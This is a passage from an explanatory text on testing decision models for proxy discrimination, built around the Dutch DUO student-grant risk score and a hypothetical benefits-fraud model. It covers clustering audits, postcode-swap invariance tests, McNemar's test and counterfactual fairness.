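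Their full method needs the model's program and data on the protected trait, and it can miss a large number of weak proxies that matter only in total. The need for the program is hard to avoid. Datta and colleagues list four reasonable requirements for a definition of proxy use:

- using the trait itself counts;
- replacing an input with something that predicts it perfectly makes no difference;
- adding an input that the model ignores makes no difference;
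- a model whose inputs are all unrelated to the trait is in the clear.

They prove that no definition can meet all four if it considers only what a model computes and not how its program is written. An outside tester can still show that a set of inputs stands in for a trait and affects decisions. That is good evidence of proxy use, but it does not show which calculation inside the model is responsible.

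### The Dutch student grant case

The student grant system that Holstege and colleagues examined shows how a proxy can go unnoticed even in a very simple rule. Dutch students who live away from their parents receive a larger grant. In 2024 vocational students received €296.51 a month if they lived away and €90.85 if they lived at home, according to Amnesty International's *Profiled Without Protection* (2024). In 2009 a newspaper reported that some students were claiming the higher rate while living with their parents. The government responded with home visits, fines and a lower burden of proof. From 2012 to 2023 DUO, the agency that pays the grants, also used a risk score to help choose whom to investigate.

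The score ran from 0 to 180 and depended on education type, age and distance from the parents' address. Its designers relied on their "experiences" and "common sense", according to Amnesty International. Distance seemed a sensible sign of a false claim because a student who moves across the country to study has an obvious reason to leave home, while one registered around the corner gains less by moving and could easily still be sleeping at their parents' house. DUO also believed that younger students and those in "lower" types of education were less likely to have left home.

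Holstege and colleagues reproduce the calculation. DUO assigned points for the combination of distance and age, added as many as 30 more based on registration records, and multiplied the total by a factor for education. The factor was 1.2 for the two lowest vocational levels, 1.1 for the two higher ones, 1.0 for higher professional education and 0.8 for university. The table gives some of the scores for students aged 19 or 20. A score of 60 or more meant "high risk", which here includes the "very high" category that began at 80.

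| Distance from parents | Vocational 1–2 | Vocational 3–4 | Higher professional | University |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m to 1 km | 114 | 105 | 95 | 76 |
| 5 to 10 km | 78 | 72 | 65 | 52 |
| 20 to 50 km | 30 | 28 | 25 | 20 |

None of the inputs recorded where students or their parents came from. Algorithm Audit, a foundation that tests algorithms for bias, later checked each input against figures from the national statistics office. In 2014, 22% of students on the higher grant had a non-European migration background, meaning that they or a parent were born outside Europe. These students tended to stay closer to their parents after moving out. They made up 42.1% of students living within a kilometre of their parents but at a different postcode, and 11.1% of those more than 50 km away, according to Algorithm Audit's *Addendum Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024). Education was an even stronger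 proxy. Students with this background made up 63.3% of those at the two lowest vocational levels and 13.2% of those at university.

Age lowered the scores of students with a non-European background, partly offsetting the effect of the other two inputs. The rule gave younger students more points, but the share of students with this background was highest among those aged 25 to 50, at 43.2%.

Algorithm Audit also examined the inputs in pairs. Among students at the two lowest vocational levels, distance from their parents was hardly a proxy for a non-European background. The share with that background was 57.5% among those living within a kilometre of their parents and 53.5% among those more than 50 km away. In the other types of education the share did change with distance, a difference that a single figure for the whole population would hide.

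In 2014 the rule rated students with a non-European background as high risk twice as often as students of Dutch origin. Officials then chose whom to check from the list, and they selected the first group 6.2 times as often. Even among students rated high risk, those with a non-European background were 5.5 times as likely to be selected, so a test of the scoring rule alone would have missed much of the problem. Algorithm Audit found no sign that individual officials were prejudiced, and suggested that work instructions might be responsible, such as the one that exempted student housing from visits.

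Missing data made the rule look fair in the overall comparison for 2019, when it rated students with a non-European background as high risk 0.9 times as often as students of Dutch origin. The rule gave no rating to 11,260 students whose parents' address was unknown. About 71% of these students had a non-European background, and many of them were probably refugees or other immigrants. Among students who did receive a rating, Algorithm Audit's counts imply that 48% of those with a non-European background were high risk, compared with 34% of everyone else.

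In June 2023, journalists reported that 367 of 376 students whom lawyers had represented against DUO had a migration background. The education minister halted the risk scoring and ordered random checks instead. In March 2024 the government apologised for indirect discrimination. In October a court ruled that evidence from the discriminatory process was invalid, and in November the minister announced a €61 million compensation plan for more than 10,000 students, according to the timeline in Algorithm Audit's *Bias analysis indirect discrimination in control process Dutch Executive Agency for Education*. DataGuidance reports that the Dutch data protection authority found no objective justification for the risk factors. In 2026 a state commission cited DUO when it advised public bodies to stop data-driven profiling altogether, according to Cursor's *State Commission*.

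### Looking for unequal treatment without group data

Holstege and colleagues used the case to see whether an auditor could have found the problem without knowing anyone's origin. They used clustering, which sorts cases into groups with similar characteristics. The audit of the 2014 data went as follows:

1. They started with all 248,649 students on the higher grant and removed 34,050 whose risk was unknown, leaving 214,599.
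2. They described each student by education type, age band and distance band, and recorded whether the rule had rated the student as high risk.
3. A program put all the students in one cluster, then repeatedly chose the cluster where the ratings varied most and split it in two, keeping similar students together. It accepted a split only if both parts were large enough and at least one had a high-risk rate no lower than before.
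4. They formed the clusters using 80% of the students and tested the differences on the other 20%. The program searches for differences, so it would find some even in random data, and a test on the same students would wrongly confirm them.
5. They then estimated how many students in each cluster had a non-European background. The statistics office had supplied this share for combinations of education, age and distance, and the researchers averaged the shares, weighting each by its number of students.

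| Students in cluster | Rated high risk | Estimated non-European background | Typical students |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35,042 | 50% | 41% | Vocational students living near their parents |
| 123,203 | 19% | 17% | Students in higher professional education |
| 56,354 | 3% | 10% | University students living far from their parents |

The clusters correlate with migration background, although the program had no information about it. Holstege and colleagues repeated the analysis for 2019 and found two clusters. In one, 46% of students were rated high risk and an estimated 36% had a non-European background. In the other, 17% were rated high risk and an estimated 14% had a non-European background.

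This is weaker evidence for the method than it appears. The program formed its clusters from the same three inputs that determined the risk score. Students with similar inputs receive similar scores, so large differences between clusters were almost inevitable, and anyone with the scoring table could have predicted them. The surprising result is the match with migration background, which the researchers could find only with figures from the statistics office. Without those figures, an auditor would have learned that the rule targeted vocational students living near their parents, but would have had to guess which protected group this affected. Holstege and colleagues present the tool as a starting point for human experts.

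Clusters based on these inputs also cannot reveal unequal treatment of students whose inputs are the same. They would not have exposed the officials' choices, which widened the gap among students with the same risk rating. The audit also left out some students, and Algorithm Audit's counts imply that about 38% of them had a non-European background, compared with 22% of the whole population.

The audit also could not show how often the rule was wrong. DUO knew whether the grant was justified for only the 3,179 students whose cases it had reviewed by hand, and there is little reason to think they were typical. Holstege and colleagues therefore compared the rates of high-risk ratings, which can show that a rule burdens one group more but not how many of those ratings were mistaken.

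Clustering is more useful when nobody can read the rule, as with a model that has learned from hundreds of inputs. Including facts that the model never receives also helps. If the benefits agency added each claimant's employer to the data, a cluster with a high flag rate might consist largely of people who work for the firm with the late payroll, which would give investigators a cause to check.

### Other ways to compare unrecorded groups

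Privacy law is a major reason agencies lack data on ethnicity. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts the collection of "special categories" of data, including ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation. Age and gender are not on the list, so testers can usually compare those groups directly. Because of the GDPR, DUO did not collect data on students' origin, and Britain's welfare department also lacks some of the data it needs. The AI Act allows organisations to process special categories where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, but Holstege and colleagues say it is still unclear how this fits with the GDPR.

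A statistics office can sometimes supply the missing data, though a private lender may not have this option. DUO supplied students' citizen service numbers, and Statistics Netherlands matched them to its own records and returned only totals. It rounded these to the nearest ten and withheld results for groups of fewer than ten people. This method is much more reliable than guessing, but the categories have limits. For example, a student whose grandparents were migrants counted as Dutch if both parents were born in the Netherlands. The method is also slow. The figures arrived in May 2024, ten months after the minister announced the investigations.

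Neighbourhood statistics are easier to obtain. The consultancy PwC, which investigated DUO for the education ministry, used migration figures by postcode and could not be fully certain that DUO had treated like cases alike. If 40% of a neighbourhood's residents have a migration background, you still cannot tell whether the students DUO visited there had one.

Surnames can indicate a person's background, but they misclassify people whose names are untypical of it. Times Higher Education's *Compensation call after students with ‘non-Dutch’ names targeted* reports that the ministry acknowledged that students with a "traditionally non-Dutch-sounding surname" were more likely to receive visits, as were those in areas with many migrants. Erasmus Magazine's *Discrimination by DUO even worse than thought* (2024) reports that the statistics office's figures later suggested a larger bias than earlier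 estimates had.

Auditors can combine surname and address to make a better guess at each person's ethnicity, but errors in these guesses can make a real gap look smaller. Suppose a model flags 10% of a minority and 5% of everyone else. Of the people the auditor labels as minority, 80% really are, and so are 10% of those labelled as majority. If the errors are unrelated to who gets flagged, the observed flag rates are

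- labelled minority: 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 5% = 9%;
- labelled majority: 0.1 × 10% + 0.9 × 5% = 5.5%.

The true gap of 5 percentage points has shrunk to 3.5.

The errors can also create a gap where none exists. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (2026) shows that this can happen when mistakes in the guessed race are related to whatever else drives the model's results. Such mistakes often follow geography and income. In the claims model, suppose the minority makes up the same share of claimants in both regions, and the model treats both groups alike within each region. The overall flag rate is then 5.4% for both. But the auditor relies on outdated neighbourhood figures and labels 40% of South claimants and 10% of North claimants as minority:

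| | South | North | Flagged | Flag rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled minority | 1,600 | 600 | 162 | 7.4% |
| Labelled majority | 2,400 | 5,400 | 378 | 4.8% |

The apparent ethnic gap is entirely a difference between regions. Guessing ethnicity from address is therefore especially risky when the tester suspects that the model relies on location, because an effect of place can look like an effect of ethnicity. One safeguard is to ask a random sample of claimants in the North and the South to volunteer their ethnicity, then measure how often the guesses are wrong in each region. The sample has to include enough flagged claimants to show whether wrong guesses are more common among them.

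## Changing what should not matter and what should

The benefits agency has barred postcode as a reason for flagging a claim, but it does not yet know whether postcode affects the claims model's decisions. It can find out by changing the postcode on real claims and seeing which decisions change. The agency does not need to know which claims are fraudulent, because the test compares the model's decisions with each other.

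### Testing without knowing the right answer

In software testing, an "oracle" is any way of telling whether a program's output is correct. Many programs have no practical oracle. *Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Cheung and Yiu, 1998) gives the example of a program that finds the shortest route through a network. If it reports a distance of 34 across a large network, nobody can easily check that there is no shorter route. But if every link has the same length in both directions, the shortest route back must also measure 34. The shortest distances from the start to a stop on the route and from that stop to the end must also add up to 34. If either check fails, the program has a fault, even though the tester does not know the true distance.

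In metamorphic testing, the tester derives a follow-up case from an original case, runs the program on both, and checks that the outputs are related as they should be. Sometimes the outputs should be identical, as when two equations in a set are swapped, which must not change the solution. A pass is weaker evidence than a failure, since the same error can affect both outputs. The method has become a prominent way to test programs without an oracle, meaning a way to tell whether an output is correct, according to *Investigating Metamorphic Fuzz Oracle Enhancement via Large Language Models* (2026).

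Fraud detection has the same difficulty, because only an investigation could show whether a claim is honest, and the agency investigates few claims. But its specification states how the decisions on two related claims should compare.

### The three test types in CheckList

Ribeiro and colleagues brought this idea to language models in a method called CheckList. Testers fill in a grid whose rows are abilities, such as understanding negation, and whose columns are three types of test:

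- A minimum functionality test uses simple cases with known answers. A model that detects the mood of a text should not class "The food is not poor" as negative.
- An invariance test might replace one person's name with another, which should not affect the mood.
- A directional test might add "You are lame" to a message, which should not make its mood more positive.

Only the minimum functionality test needs a correct answer for each case. The other two tests, which the agency's specification already includes, work on unlabelled data.

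One invariance test swapped place names in tweets to airlines, for example replacing Cuba with Canada. A model failed on a tweet only if the predicted mood changed and its probability moved by more than 0.1. In November 2019, the failure rate was 7.0% for Microsoft's commercial model, 20.8% for Google's and 14.8% for Amazon's. In a directional test, adding a negative phrase made Google's model rate 34.6% of tweets as noticeably more positive. These results are dated, but the location swap carries over directly to fraud detection, because a postcode is as irrelevant to whether someone reports their income honestly as a place name is to the mood of a tweet.

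The Microsoft team found new faults in its own model in a session of about five hours, during which it devised roughly 30 tests and ran about 20. In a second study, 18 people with experience of language models spent two hours testing a model that detects duplicate questions. Those who worked unaided found an average of 2.2 significant faults each. A list of abilities to test raised the average to 5.5, and adding templates that generate test sentences raised it to 6.2. Although the templates increased the cases per test from 5 to 198, most of the improvement came from knowing what to test. Each group had only six people, but the differences support writing a specification before generating large numbers of claims.

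### Swapping the postcode on 1,000 claims

For a table of claims, the procedure is simpler than for text, because the tester can change one field exactly.

1. Choose the cases. The agency draws 1,000 claims at random from the South, including claims that the model did not flag.
2. Score them twice without changing anything. A model with a random element, as many language models have, may change its decision anyway, and the tester needs to know how often.
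3. Change the field. The agency replaces each postcode with that of a randomly chosen North claim and leaves the other four inputs alone.
4. Score the altered claims, and keep both the old and the new score for each one.
5. Count the flips in each direction.

The claims model always gives the same score to the same claim. It flags 90 of the 1,000 originals, and the swap produces these results:

| | Flagged with North postcode | Not flagged with North postcode | Total |
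|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged with South postcode | 32 | 58 | 90 |
| Not flagged with South postcode | 3 | 907 | 910 |
| Total | 35 | 965 | 1,000 |

The decision changes for 61 claims, a flip rate of 6.1%. The model flags so few claims that even a swap that removed every flag and added none would have a flip rate of only 9%. Of the 90 claimants facing investigation, 58 (64%) would have escaped it with a North postcode. The flip rate alone would hide this dependence on postcode, so the agency should publish both figures and state what each is a percentage of.

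The swap also helps explain the gap between the regions. The late payroll alone cannot account for the 58 lost flags, because the mismatch with tax records stayed the same in every pair. Giving these South claims North postcodes cuts their flag rate from 9% to 3.5%, close to the North's 3%.

The choice of replacement postcode determines which biases the test can detect. Swapping one South postcode for another can reveal a model that penalises particular neighbourhoods, which a swap between regions might miss. Giving South postcodes to North claims shows whether the effect also works in reverse. The agency could also try every postcode on every claim and count a claim as a failure if any postcode changes its decision. Trying more postcodes can raise this flip rate but never lower it, so it is not comparable with the 6.1% from a single replacement per claim.

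### Testing whether the flips favour one side

Because this model always gives the same answer to the same claim, a single decision that flips when only the postcode is changed proves that postcode influences the model. A statistical test can help judge whether that influence generally works against South claimants or the agency happened to draw a lopsided sample.

Comparing 9% with 3.5% as if they came from two separate groups would be a mistake, since both figures describe the same claims. McNemar's test is designed for such pairs. It ignores the 939 claims whose decision stayed the same and compares the lost flags, *b*, with the gained flags, *c*:

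χ² = (*b* − *c*)² / (*b* + *c*) = (58 − 3)² / (58 + 3) ≈ 49.6.

If a swap were equally likely to remove a flag or add one, a result above 3.84 would occur about 5% of the time, and a result of 49.6 or more would occur less than once in a billion tests. The effect on South claimants is therefore systematic.

A low result on McNemar's test would not have shown that the model ignored postcode. If 30 claims had lost a flag and 30 had gained one, the test would give zero, although postcode would have decided 60 cases. *Fairness Testing* (Galhotra, Brun and Meliou, 2017) describes a similar case, in which a lender approves a random 30% of one racial group and the 30% of another group who have the most savings. The approval rates are equal, but the lender treats applications differently according to race. McNemar's test measures whether flips in one direction outnumber flips in the other, so the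 agency also needs the flip rate.

### Scores near the threshold

Whether a decision flips depends on the claim's original score. Suppose scores run from 0 to 100, the model flags claims above 70, and a South postcode adds exactly 5 points to every score. Removing those 5 points would cancel the flags of claims that scored between 70 and 75 and leave all other decisions unchanged. The number of flips would depend on both the size of the effect and the number of claims in that band. Removing a fixed addition could never create a new flag, so the three gained flags show that the effect varies, perhaps because some North postcodes raise scores more than some South ones.

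Counting flips also misses some large effects. A claim whose score drops from 60 to 40 when the postcode changes keeps the same decision, but the same drop would flip the decision if the agency later lowered its threshold to 50. The agency should therefore also report changes in score, separately for claims near the threshold and far from it.

At the other extreme, a drop from 70.1 to 69.9 flips the decision through a tiny effect. CheckList's tolerance of 0.1 would exclude changes like this, which makes sense if scores vary a little at random. The tolerance is harder to justify when the input is barred and the model's scores do not vary at random, because the claimant still faces an investigation that a different address would have avoided. Many tiny flips would nevertheless call for a different response from a few large ones, because they suggest that the agency's cutoff falls where many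 claimants have nearly identical scores.

A single average can hide other patterns. *Invariance Testing For Machine Learning Models* (Liao, 2024) gives the example of an image model that works well when pictures are tilted by less than 10 degrees and badly when they are tilted further. Its average accuracy would be poor, but would not show that the problem starts at 10 degrees. Breaking down the claims model's flips by amount claimed, account age and replacement postcode might show that nearly all involve a few neighbourhoods.

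### Why the model must also respond to evidence

A model that flagged everybody or nobody would have a flip rate of zero for every input, so it would pass every invariance test. Invariance is also undesirable for some inputs. Liao points out that a surveillance system should recognise an object whatever its size, whereas a farm system that grades vegetables by size must respond to it.

In *Cross-functional Analysis of Generalization in Behavioral Learning* (2023), Luz de Araujo and Roth took a language model that could already judge whether film reviews were positive or negative and trained it further on CheckList's invariance and directional tests alone. Afterwards it classed 95% of ordinary reviews as negative, when 47% were, and 0.3% of the simple sentences in CheckList's minimum functionality tests as negative, when 43% were. It passed the invariance and directional tests by giving nearly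 the same answer to every text of a given kind, so changes to a text hardly ever altered the result.

To guard against this, the agency pairs its invariance tests with directional ones. Let *m* be a claim's mismatch with tax records, *x* its other inputs and *s* the model's score. A larger mismatch should never lower the score:

*s*(*m* + *d*, *x*) ≥ *s*(*m*, *x*) for every *d* > 0.

The agency can add £100, £500 and £2,000 of undeclared wages to each claim and look for scores that fall. It should use several amounts because a model might respond properly to a large mismatch and wrongly to a small one. The same approach works for lending. In *Lazy Testing of Machine-Learning Models* (2025), Isychev, Wüstholz and Christakis give the rule that an applicant who qualifies for a loan on a salary of 50,000 should still qualify on 55,000.

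A model that gives every claim the same score also passes this test, because its scores never fall. Some tests must therefore require a change. The agency's specification already requires undeclared wages to raise the score. For the amount claimed, it requires only that a larger amount not lower the score, which is reasonable because a large claim is not necessarily more likely to be fraudulent than a small one.

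Minimum functionality tests check the model on a few cases with set answers. The model should flag a claim that leaves out a full year's wages, and it should not flag a small claim with an old bank account and no mismatch. The agency has to supply the answers itself, so it should choose cases on which its investigators agree.

Directional tests can also be too easy to pass. Luz de Araujo and Roth found that their original model's average confidence in its predictions was 0.97. Some tests required that a change not make the model more confident, but its confidence had almost no room to rise. For the same reason, a claim that already scores 99 out of 100 is a poor choice for testing whether more evidence raises the score.

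When a supplier charges for each use of a model, scoring every claim twice can get expensive. Isychev and colleagues built a tool, LaZ, that skips any model call whose output cannot affect the test result. It found the same faults as its predecessor, typically 33% faster. Suppose the agency checks only that a flagged claim stays flagged when the mismatch grows. An unflagged claim cannot fail this test, so only the 90 flagged claims among the 1,000 from the South need a second call. If the agency also wants to compare scores, every claim needs a second call.

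### Searching for failing cases automatically

Real claims may not include the combinations of attributes that expose a fault. Programs can generate claims with new combinations, but they cannot test every possible one. The datasets in *Causally Perturbed Fairness Testing* (Du and Chen, 2025) allow between 9.2 million and about 4 quadrillion different cases.

Themis, a tool built by Galhotra and colleagues, tests a system on randomly sampled inputs. It needs a description of valid inputs and a way to run the system. For each sampled case, it tries other values of the chosen trait until the decision changes or no values remain. The share of cases with a change is a flip rate over all possible inputs. The researchers applied Themis to 20 decision systems, 12 of which came from work on avoiding discrimination. One decision tree, trained not to discriminate by gender, still changed its output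 for more than 11% of individuals when their gender changed, and for 38% when their race changed, which a test of gender alone would have missed.

Random sampling finds common faults quickly. If 1% of possible cases fail, 300 random cases have a 95% chance of including at least one failure, since 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95. But if one in a million fails, you need about three million cases for the same chance.

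*Automated Directed Fairness Testing* (Udeshi, Arora and Chattopadhyay, 2018) presents Aequitas, a program that searches at random for failures and then looks near each one. It changes an input other than the protected trait by a small step, tries every value of the trait again, and repeats. The most advanced version learns which inputs and directions keep producing failures, and favours them. This works because most models give similar outputs for similar inputs, so failures tend to cluster. On models that predict income from census records, up to 70% of the cases that Aequitas generated were failures. Because Aequitas deliberately searches near known failures, this figure does not measure the share of people the models treat unfairly.

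Later tools use information about the data to guide the search. Du and Chen's CausalFT estimates which ordinary input the protected trait affects most, such as marital status for age. It varies both while an existing search program changes the other inputs. It improved the results in 1,209 of 1,296 comparisons, or 93%. However, it counts pairs that differ in both age and marital status, so marital status alone may cause some of the changed decisions. To attribute a changed decision to age, a tester has to recheck the pair with only age changed.

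Search can find faults but cannot prove there are none. *Uncovering Discrimination Clusters* (Akash, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) combines search with mathematical proof in a tool called HyFair. The tool translates a neural network into equations and inequalities, and a solver tries to prove that changing protected traits never alters the output by more than a set tolerance. If the network breaks this rule, the solver can return a pair of cases that shows it. A random search then starts from that pair to find the person whose results vary most. In a census example with 90 combinations of protected traits, the worst case HyFair found had outputs at about 18 distinct levels on average, compared with about 9 for an earlier tool. The proof requires the network's internal weights, so a buyer who can only submit claims has to rely on search.

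A list of several thousand failures is hard to act on. *Fairness Invariants* (Akash, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes Remi, a tool that looks for short rules describing where the failures occur. In a simple hiring program, Remi changed the ethnicity of 30,000 invented applicants, adjusted the college ranking that depended on ethnicity, and found that 2,250 decisions changed. A decision tree then produced 97 rules that covered 98% of those changes. One rule, for applicants with about 12 to 15 years' experience and a middling college ranking, covered 301 of them. An organisation can use such rules to send risky cases to a person instead of deciding them automatically. In tests on neural networks, this kind of safeguard cut discriminatory decisions by 40% to 70%.

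### The dispute over unrealistic cases

Programs that combine inputs freely can produce people who could not exist, such as a married six-year-old. *Fairness Testing* (2022), a survey of the field, found no guarantee that generated cases were legitimate or natural, and treated this as an open problem. *Information-Theoretic Testing and Debugging of Fairness Defects in Deep Neural Networks* (2023) acknowledges that unrealistic cases can lead its own method to overstate discrimination. Its remedy is to add rules, such as one that nobody below a certain age is married. These rules remove impossible cases but leave many that are possible but very rare.

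*Latent Imitator* (2023) argues for generating cases that are likely to occur in the population, because they better reveal unfair behaviour in practice. But Galhotra and colleagues argue that testers who use only typical inputs may miss discrimination that affects unusual people. Themis can therefore measure flips over all possible inputs or over a sample representing a particular organisation's customers.

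The agency's specification says that postcode must never affect the score, and even a strange claim can prove that the model breaks this rule. To estimate how many people this harms, the agency needs real claims. A model may behave erratically on combinations far from its training data, and a thousand failures there may affect nobody. The agency can use search to find faults, then look for real claims close to each failing case. A fault is urgent if there are several, but the agency should record it even if there are none, since next year's claims may be different.

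Even the simple postcode swap produces some unusual claims, because it gives people in the South a northern address but leaves their bank branch unchanged. *TabChange* (Dahal, Kacker and colleagues, 2026) suggests changing a field alone only if it is weakly related to the others, and otherwise adjusting the related fields too.

### How many cases and how many tests

Themis keeps sampling until its estimate is precise enough. For a flip rate *p* measured on *n* cases, the margin of error at 95% confidence is approximately

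1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

For the South claims, this gives 6.1% plus or minus 1.5 percentage points. Reducing the margin to 1 point would take about 2,200 claims. The share of flags that depend on postcode is much less certain, because it is based on only 90 flagged claims. Its margin is about 10 points, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 54% to 74%. To narrow this range, the agency can swap the postcodes on all 360 flagged claims in the South. This is more efficient than drawing more claims at random, since more than nine in ten are unflagged.

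When no decisions flip, the formula wrongly gives a margin of zero, however few cases the agency has tested. A better rule of thumb is that zero flips in *n* random cases rules out a true flip rate above about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. If none of 1,000 claims flip, the true rate could still be 0.3%, or 12 of the South's 4,000 claims.

These calculations apply only to random samples. *Wasserstein projection distance for fairness testing of regression models* (2025) points out that programs that search for failures usually report that failing cases exist but do not measure whether differences between groups are statistically significant. The number of failures that Aequitas finds near a known fault cannot be used as *p*.

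Running many tests raises the chance of a false alarm. Suppose the agency uses McNemar's test on 20 different changes, none of which favours either side. If it treats each result above 3.84 as significant, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64% when the tests are independent (1 − 0.95²⁰). A simple correction is to divide the 5% risk by the number of tests. Each result must then exceed about 9.1 to be significant, and the postcode result of 49.6 still does. This correction applies to claims about direction. If the model has no random variation, a single flip still proves that the change influenced the decision, however many tests the agency ran.

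The number of possible tests grows quickly when inputs may act together: five inputs can form 31 sets. Themis reduces the work by skipping sets whose result follows from that of a smaller set. If changing postcode alone flips more than the permitted share of decisions, allowing changes to postcode, branch or both must flip at least as many, so the program can skip every larger set that contains postcode. This typically shrinks the number of test cases by a factor of a hundred or a thousand. The shortcut does not apply to a test that always changes both fields together, because the two effects might cancel out.

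### Setting a pass mark

No statistical formula can determine how many flips are acceptable. Themis and Aequitas both let the user set the limit. *Software Fairness Testing in Practice* (2025) notes that the appropriate measure of fairness also depends on the application. The agency should choose its limits before it sees the results, or it will be tempted to choose ones that the model already meets.

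Even a low limit on the flip rate can allow a lot of harm. If the agency permits a 1% flip rate in the South, postcode could decide 40 of the 4,000 claims there. If all 40 are flags that disappear when the postcode changes, they make up 11% of the region's 360 flags. A limit on the share of flags that depend on postcode is easier to relate to the people under investigation.

The right limit for changes to postcode alone is zero. The agency can guarantee this by removing the field and retraining the model, since a model that never receives postcode cannot respond to a change in it. Zero is not realistic for every test. The claims model, for example, will keep failing the late-payroll test until the agency gives it better information about the mismatch. Until then, the agency could set a temporary limit and have a person check the affected claims before an investigation starts.

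Where the limit is above zero, the agency should require evidence that the true rate is below it, because an observed rate just under the limit may be due to chance. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 0.5% of decisions flip, the agency needs about 600 random claims with no flips, or a larger sample with a few.

Some failures are worse than others. Participants in the CheckList study rated each fault from 1 (no fault) to 5 (a fault that should keep any model out of use). If adding undeclared wages to a case lowers its fraud score, an agency could treat the fault as moderate if no decision changes and severe if an obvious fraud escapes investigation. But a weighted total would be a poor basis for approval, because good results on easy tests could outweigh a severe failure.

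Passing an easy test can be weak evidence that a model is fair. Ribeiro and colleagues found that the commercial models they tested correctly treated simple sentences such as "I am a black woman" as neutral, but concluded only that these models were not unfair enough to fail such an easy test. One of the research models they tested always rated sentences negative when they described the speaker as black, atheist, gay or lesbian.

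### When a model learns the tests

Failing cases can be used to retrain a model. Udeshi and colleagues retrained models on failures that Aequitas had found, and reduced the estimated share of failing inputs by as much as 94%. They added only a portion of the failures because the generated cases were unlikely to resemble the real data, and too many could distort the model. Their estimate came from new random cases of the same kind of test, so it did not show whether the models had improved on other kinds.

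Luz de Araujo and Roth trained language models on parts of the CheckList suite and tested them on parts they had held back. The models did best on new cases of tests they had already seen. For models that judge sentiment, a score combining test results with ordinary accuracy averaged 86 out of 100 on new tests of an ability covered in training. It fell to 78 when the whole ability was new, and to 70 when the type of test was new, such as directional tests for a model trained only on the other two types.

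Some models learned the wording of a test instead of the skill behind it. For example, "Is Natalie dating Sophia?" means the same with the names reversed, but "Is Matthew lying to Nicole?" does not. A model trained on only one of these patterns could learn to give the same answer to both. Further training on the tests alone also damaged performance on ordinary data. The average score across the three tasks was 67.5, compared with 88.0 when the researchers mixed ordinary examples into that training.

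The agency should withhold some tests from whoever trains the model, including whole kinds of change as well as extra claims. Suppose a supplier knows that the agency will swap postcodes, so it removes postcode from the model. The flip rate for that test drops to zero. But the retrained model may put more weight on bank branch, which reveals much the same thing, and only a test that changes the branch would expose this.

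## Changing a trait when other inputs depend on it

Suppose the agency retrains the claims model without postcode and sets the threshold so that it again flags 540 claims. The new model will always pass the postcode swap because it doesn't use postcode. But it flags 340 of the South's 4,000 claims (8.5%) and 200 of the North's 6,000 (3.3%), so most of the gap between the regions remains.

Some of that gap may come from the late payroll and the rest from the bank branch, which the swap doesn't change. To find out what would have happened to a claimant who lived elsewhere, the tester has to change the region and everything that depends on it.

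### Removing an input and retraining

In *The Fairness of Credit Scoring Models* (2022; published in *Management Science* in January 2026), Hurlin, Pérignon and Saurin examined 1,000 consumer loans in Germany, 310 of them to women. They trained six kinds of model to predict default without using gender. Most passed a statistical test of whether men and women were equally likely to get a good rating, but a neural network failed. A decision tree passed or failed depending on which settings the researchers let their tuning program try.

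They took a version of the tree that failed, removed one input at a time and retrained it. Dropping credit history, savings or the purpose of the loan left a significant gap between men and women. A retrained model tends to use another input, or a combination of inputs, that correlates with the missing one. When removing an input did close the gap, it usually made the tree much less accurate. Without the applicant's bank account status, the tree's AUC, the chance that it ranks a random good borrower above a random bad one, fell from 0.839 to 0.673.

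Atif and Giudici (2026), in *A Rank Graduation metric for Algorithmic fairness*, ran a similar experiment on 446,902 mortgage applications filed in New York State in 2017. They trained four kinds of model to predict refusals without using race, then removed each input in turn and retrained. They tested whether the models' errors (the distance between the predicted chance of refusal and the actual outcome) followed the same pattern in two racial groups, the smaller of which made up 9% of applicants. The patterns differed significantly after every removal they report, including when the removed input was the neighbourhood's minority population. The test compares errors between groups and does not measure the models' reliance on race.

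Dropping the purpose of the loan appears to have made the difference between the groups larger, although Atif and Giudici conclude that it improves fairness the most. They base this on their fairness score, which rose in all four models. But the test statistic that measures the difference between the groups also rose in all four, from 19 to 41 in one case. The test statistic is the better guide because, in their own simulation, deliberately unfair models got higher fairness scores when one group was much larger than the other.

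Lenders can also alter a proxy instead of dropping it. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* gives the example of credit history length, which helps to predict repayment but can also reveal an applicant's age. Trimming the longest histories would prevent them from identifying older people while keeping some of the useful information. The paper generalises this with a second model that learns how to correct the proxy for each applicant. On synthetic and public data, models using the corrected inputs predicted better than models without the proxy. But the method corrects one input at a time, so it does not handle complex proxies.

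### Counterfactual fairness

A more ambitious approach is to work out what a person's whole record would have looked like if one fact about them had been different. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, call a model counterfactually fair if, for every person and every alternative value *a′* of the trait,

P(*Ŷ*(*a*, *U*) = *y* | *X* = *x*, *A* = *a*) = P(*Ŷ*(*a′*, *U*) = *y* | *X* = *x*, *A* = *a*).

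Here *A* is the trait, *X* the person's other recorded facts and *Ŷ* the model's output. *U* is the background factors, which are unrecorded influences on the person's record that the trait does not cause. Both sides describe the same person, who actually has trait *a* and record *x*. The left side is the model's output for that person as they are, and the right side is its output after changing the trait to *a′* and making any resulting changes to the rest of the record.

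Computing this requires a causal model, a set of equations that state how each fact depends on its causes. In a small version for the retrained claims model, *A* is 1 for the South and 0 for the North. *B* is the number of past fraud reports per 1,000 customers at the claimant's branch, which is how the model represents the branch. *T* is the number of points that the model adds for a mismatch with tax records. The equations are

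*B* = 10 + 4*A* + *U* and *T* = 10*A* + *V*.

*U* covers everything besides region that affects which branch a person uses. *V* covers everything besides region that affects the mismatch, including any hidden wages. The 10 extra points in the South come from the late payroll. A claimant's amount and account age add 30 points in every region, so the score is 30 + 2*B* + *T*. The model flags scores above 70.

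One South claimant has *B* = 17 and *T* = 15, which gives a score of 79 and a flag. The calculation then has three steps:

1. Infer the background factors from the record. *U* = 17 − 10 − 4 = 3, and *V* = 15 − 10 = 5.
2. Change the region by setting *A* to 0.
3. Recompute everything that depends on region. *B* becomes 13, *T* becomes 5 and the score becomes 30 + 26 + 5 = 61.

This claimant would not have been investigated if they had lived in the North, but changing the postcode on the form would have made no difference. These equations give exact values for *U* and *V*, but a record is often compatible with many values, so the tester has to average over them. This is why the definition uses probabilities.

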